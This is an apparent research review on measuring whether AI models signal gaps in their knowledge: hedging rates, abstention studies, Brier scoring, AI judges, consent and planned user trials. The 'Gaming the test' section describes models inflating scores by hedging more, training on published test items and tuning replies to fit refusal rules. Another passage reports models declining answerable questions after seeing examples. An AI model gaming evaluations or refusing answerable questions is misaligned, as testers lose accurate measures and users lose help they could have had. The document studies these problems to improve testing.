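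For each item, the residents record why a model might lack the answer. The fact may be unpublished, hard to find, known only through conversation or experience, too recent, or not yet decided, like the result of a future vote. Separate labels show which gaps a model overlooks. *Hallucination as Output-Boundary Misclassification* (Hintsanen, 2026) tested three older models on five types of item, with ten of each. A filter based on consistency and overlap with the supplied text worked on most types but let GPT-4o answer seven of the ten items whose sources contradicted each other. The model had picked one source and repeated it consistently. An instruction to abstain fixed those cases but made GPT-4o decline one of the ten answerable items. The samples are tiny, but one overall score would have hidden both problems.

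Finally, the tester marks whether the model named the right gap, such as a committee's letter missing from the file, and whether it suggested a useful next step. The test might give up to two points for each. Similarly, in an experiment in *Rewarding Efficient Reasoning Improves Abstention on Underspecified Tasks in Reasoning Models* (2026), people who judged a problem unanswerable had to write down what information was missing.

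| Reply | Right gap | Useful next step |
|---|---|---|
| "AI can make mistakes." | 0 | 0 |
| "Local opinion may matter, so check with residents." | 1 | 1 |
| "Nobody can know what the neighbours think." | 0 | 0 |
| "The file has no letter from the neighbourhood committee. Ask the clerk whether one has arrived." | 2 | 2 |

The third reply sounds humble but is false, and would discourage the applicant from making a phone call that could settle the matter.

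### Why the hedging rate misleads

Suppose a test has 100 questions that a model lacks the information to answer and 100 that it can answer. Model A hedges on 90% of the unanswerable questions and 85% of the answerable ones, while model B hedges on 70% and 10%.

| | Model A | Model B |
|---|---|---|
| Hedges on 100 unknowable questions | 90 | 70 |
| Hedges on 100 knowable questions | 85 | 10 |
| Difference | 5 points | 60 points |
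| Chance that a hedged question is unknowable | 51% | 88% |
| Chance that an unhedged question is unknowable | 40% | 25% |

Before reading a reply, a user knows that a question has a 50% chance of being unknowable, and a hedge from A barely changes that estimate, even though A looks better when only the unknowable questions are counted. A's 5-point difference could also be chance, since the margin of error with this many questions is about 9 points.

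A leaves only ten unknowable questions unhedged, compared with B's 30, so a cautious user might still prefer it. B could also get down to ten by adding hedges at random to two thirds of its unhedged answers. It would then hedge on 90% of the unknowable questions, as A does, but on only 70% of the knowable ones, which is still better than A. The difference between the two rates is therefore more informative than either rate alone, though a tester should report all three figures.

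Real models can resemble model A. *Arctic Questions, Missing Answers* (Wilcox, Gao and colleagues, 2026) tested eight models on 194 multiple-choice questions about Arctic research, each with an option to abstain. A second version replaced the right answer with another wrong one.

| Model | Abstained with the right answer present | Abstained with it removed | Difference |
|---|---|---|---|
| ChatGPT Astra | 63.0% | 74.1% | 11.1 points |
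| Claude Fable 5.1 | 36.1% | 46.9% | 10.8 points |
| Claude Sonnet 5 | 48.5% | 51.0% | 2.5 points |
| ChatGPT 5.6 Sol | 0.2% | 2.1% | 1.9 points |

The difference averaged 5.05 points across the eight models and was statistically significant only for Astra and Fable 5.1. Sonnet 5 abstained about half the time whether or not the right answer was there.

The small differences do not prove that the models hedge carelessly. Wilcox and colleagues count abstaining as a mistake whenever the right answer is among the options, but a model that has never learned the finding is right to abstain in both versions. Astra abstained most and was the most accurate when it answered. No Arctic expert reviewed the questions. Giving the model the document, as in the zoning pairs, removes much of this ambiguity.

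### Scoring confidence as well as hedges

When a model states its confidence as a percentage, a tester can plot its accuracy against the share of questions it answers. Zhang, Wang and colleagues (2026), in *Strong yet Controllable LLM Abstention without Learning to Abstain*, show why this is needed with two imaginary models. One answers 5% of questions and gets 99% of them right, while the other answers 80% and gets 90% right. These figures don't show which model is better at choosing when to abstain, because the second might also be 99% accurate if it answered only the 5% of questions it was surest about.

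To draw the plot, the tester ranks a model's answers by confidence and calculates the accuracy of the top 10%, the top 20% and so on. In the earlier ten-question example, the better model's accuracy would rise from 60% to 80% as its answer rate fell from 100% to 50%. A model with the same confidence in every answer can only withhold at random, so its accuracy would stay at 60% on average. Comparing models at the same answer rate prevents random withholding from looking like good judgement.

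The comparison should also distinguish knowing more from signalling limits better. Zhang and colleagues compared a model trained to abstain with its untrained version, withholding the untrained version's answers when repeated attempts disagreed. In both cases, the untrained model had got about 84% of the unanswered questions wrong. The trained model's advantage came from giving more right answers. Similarly, a local advice assistant with better search could make fewer errors without being any better at recognising what its search had missed.

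Percentages also need a proper scoring rule, meaning one under which a model does best on average by stating its true belief. The Brier score is proper. Suppose a model believes that a board has a 70% chance of approving a porch. If it states q, its expected penalty is

0.7 × (1 − q)² + 0.3 × q²

The expected penalty is lowest, at 0.21, when q is 70%. It rises to 0.25 if the model states 90% and to 0.30 if it states 100%. If the tester used the plain distance between forecast and outcome instead, the expected penalty would be 0.7 − 0.4q, which is lowest when the model states 100%. For East Boston's appeals, a constant forecast of 91% would have a Brier score of 0.082, so a model has to score below that to show that its forecasts reflect any information about individual cases.

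For answers without percentages, the tester can subtract points for errors using the threshold rule. Cooke's seed questions serve the same purpose for ranges.

### Gaming the test

The easiest way for a model to raise its score is to hedge more, but the difference between the two rates should expose this. Abstention can also depend on the test's format. In *LLM Abstention Can Be a Prompt Artifact, in Addition to Genuine Uncertainty* (2025), models abstained on up to 34.5% of true-or-false questions but at most 7.4% of questions with four options. Without the "Unknown" option, models correctly answered 52.5% to 83.4% of the true-or-false questions they had declined. Both halves of a matched pair therefore need the same format.

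Examples in a model's instructions can also make it decline more often. In *Dissociating Answerability from Extraction in LLM Question Answering over Radiology Reports* (2026), 13 models declined 272 more answerable questions when researchers showed them an example of an unanswerable one. The models had earlier answered those questions nearly as well as the ones they kept answering, so the added refusals did not clearly screen out weak answers.

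A developer can also train a model for the test. In *AbstentionOPSD* (2026), training on a single problem with a missing sentence made a model abstain more on other unanswerable problems, while training on the same problem with the sentence restored did not. Training on a few published test items could therefore change a model's score, so testers should keep some items private and include towns and kinds of missing information that no published example covers.

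A model can also be tuned to fit the scoring rules. *MARO* (2026), a study of question answering over Korean regional policy reports, counted a reply with a set refusal phrase as a clean refusal if it was under 400 characters and as a hedge if it was longer. Under such a rule, a model could turn a clean refusal into a hedge by adding a polite paragraph.

### AI judges

Marking thousands of replies by hand is expensive, so testers often use another model as the judge. In the Indian health study, two AI judges gave nearly every reply top marks, while human ratings varied much more. The judges' scores correlated at about 0.40 with each other but only about 0.13 with the human ratings. Averaging the scores of two such judges would make the result look more reliable without bringing it much closer to what residents thought.

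AI judges do better with a narrow task and a reference answer, but the task has to suit the judge. On 120 replies, PhantomBench's judge agreed with four human checkers on whether a reply abstained about as well as they agreed with each other. In the test with the Peking University question, a judge that had the reference answers matched human markers 93.5% of the time. In *MARO*, however, the AI judge agreed with human reviewers about refusals in only 45 of 80 cases, while the keyword rule agreed in 67.

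An AI judge could check whether a reply giving local advice mentions a missing fact, such as a letter from a committee, provided that a resident has recorded that fact as missing. Residents should mark whether the suggested next step would work, because a judge model may lack local information, such as that the town's clerk works only on Tuesdays, and may share the tested model's stereotypes about the neighbourhood.

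### Disagreement, privacy and consent

Experts can disagree even when the answer is in print. The two lawyers in the study of Los Angeles, London and Sydney had an agreement score (Cohen's kappa) of 0.66, where 0 is the agreement expected by chance and 1 is perfect agreement. Residents will probably disagree more about whether a street is quiet. Some sleep at the front of the building and others at the back, so a tester should record what each person observed before deciding that anyone is wrong.

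If residents still disagree, the tester can record the split in the answer key. Suppose 12 of 20 residents call the street quiet. A majority vote would make "quiet" the only correct answer. The tester can instead ask the model what share of residents would call the street quiet, and give credit for an estimate near 60%.

The choice of residents also affects the result. Earlier research that Hamna and colleagues cite found that people from outside a region were more likely to accept exaggerated or stereotyped depictions of it as representative. But local judges are not a complete safeguard. In *Knowing Is Not Telling* (2026), a study of how models describe communities that live across borders, community members scored replies against reference cards that the lead author had compiled. Their agreement with the cards could not show whether the cards were right, and the paper describes outside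 review of the cards as only a partial check.

These studies also provide precedents for consent. Hamna and colleagues paid contributors 10 rupees for each question and 20 for each evaluation, told them to leave out personal information, and removed identifying details from the chatbot logs they received. *Knowing Is Not Telling* gave unpaid volunteers a bilingual information sheet, warned them that the subject could be politically sensitive, and replaced their names with pseudonyms.

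Local knowledge raises problems that those measures do not solve. A pseudonym gives little protection if only one household lives opposite the depot. When the merchant's clerk mentions a roofer's unpaid bills, the roofer has not agreed to take part, and the accusation may be wrong. Some knowledge also does harm once it is public, such as which houses are empty in winter or which path a woman takes to avoid someone.

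A test of signalling can avoid much of this by recording that a fact is missing from public sources without recording the fact itself. For example, a tester might note that the merchant's clerk has relevant information that no public source contains, without mentioning the bills. Contributors could also decide separately whether testers may use an item privately and whether they may publish it. Both ideas are proposals. A tester who doesn't record the fact also can't check later whether a model guessed it correctly.

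### Tests that age

Publishing a test item can make it less useful for testing later models. Once a question about the lorry and its answer are online, the fact is documented, and a later model may learn it. A model could also learn from a published list of invented firms that they are fake. Jung and Gonen address this with a procedure that can generate new names.

The safest questions about outcomes concern events that have not happened yet. *FIFA World Cup 2026 as a Contamination-Free Benchmark for LLM Forecasting Agents* (2026) used the tournament's 104 matches to score four models separately on whether their probabilities were right, whether their bets made money and whether they identified their own errors. *Agentic Forecasting with Structured Linguistic Beliefs* (2026) lists several tests that keep adding questions, including FutureX, which adds them daily. Decisions by a county's zoning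 boards could supply a smaller set of such questions every month.

If testers have to use past events, they can look for signs that a model already knew the results. *Wisdom of LLM Crowds* (2026) compares how accurate and how extreme each model's forecasts are on questions settled before and after its training cut-off. Much better results on the earlier questions suggest memory rather than forecasting skill. For a local test, testers also need to search for published results before each run, because someone may have posted the board's decision the previous evening.

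### Measuring what users do

A model could do well on all of these tests and still not help anyone. The medical trial with 1,298 people found a large difference between the models' knowledge and their users' conclusions. Chen and colleagues used a simulation, not real diners, to estimate how restaurant recommendations would shift spending.

A proposed trial of local advice could recruit people who are about to hire a roofer. Everyone would use the same assistant with the same sources, but researchers would randomly assign each household to one of three versions: one that doesn't mention its limits, one that adds a general disclaimer, and one that adds a specific gap statement. Because neighbours might compare answers, it may be better to assign whole streets to the same version.

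Researchers would first record whether the homeowner contacted a useful source before signing a contract. They should ask the homeowner what the source said, because people may claim to have made a call they only intended to make. Later, the researchers would record whether the final bill matched the quote and whether the roof leaked within two winters.

Testing the early outcome, whether homeowners check with someone, takes far fewer people than testing for leaks. If 20% check after a general disclaimer and 30% do after a gap statement, about 290 people per group would give an 80% chance of detecting the difference at the usual 5% significance level. Detecting a fall in leaks from 10% to 8% would take about 3,200 per group. Assigning whole streets instead of individual homeowners would increase both numbers.

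The trial should include some cases in which the assistant already has the important facts, and count how often people make unnecessary calls, because more phone calls would not always be an improvement. A good gap statement would increase calls mainly when the assistant lacked an important fact. The researchers would also need a rule for urgent information. If they learn that a firm's insurance has lapsed, they should tell every homeowner considering that firm, even though this would make the three groups more alike.
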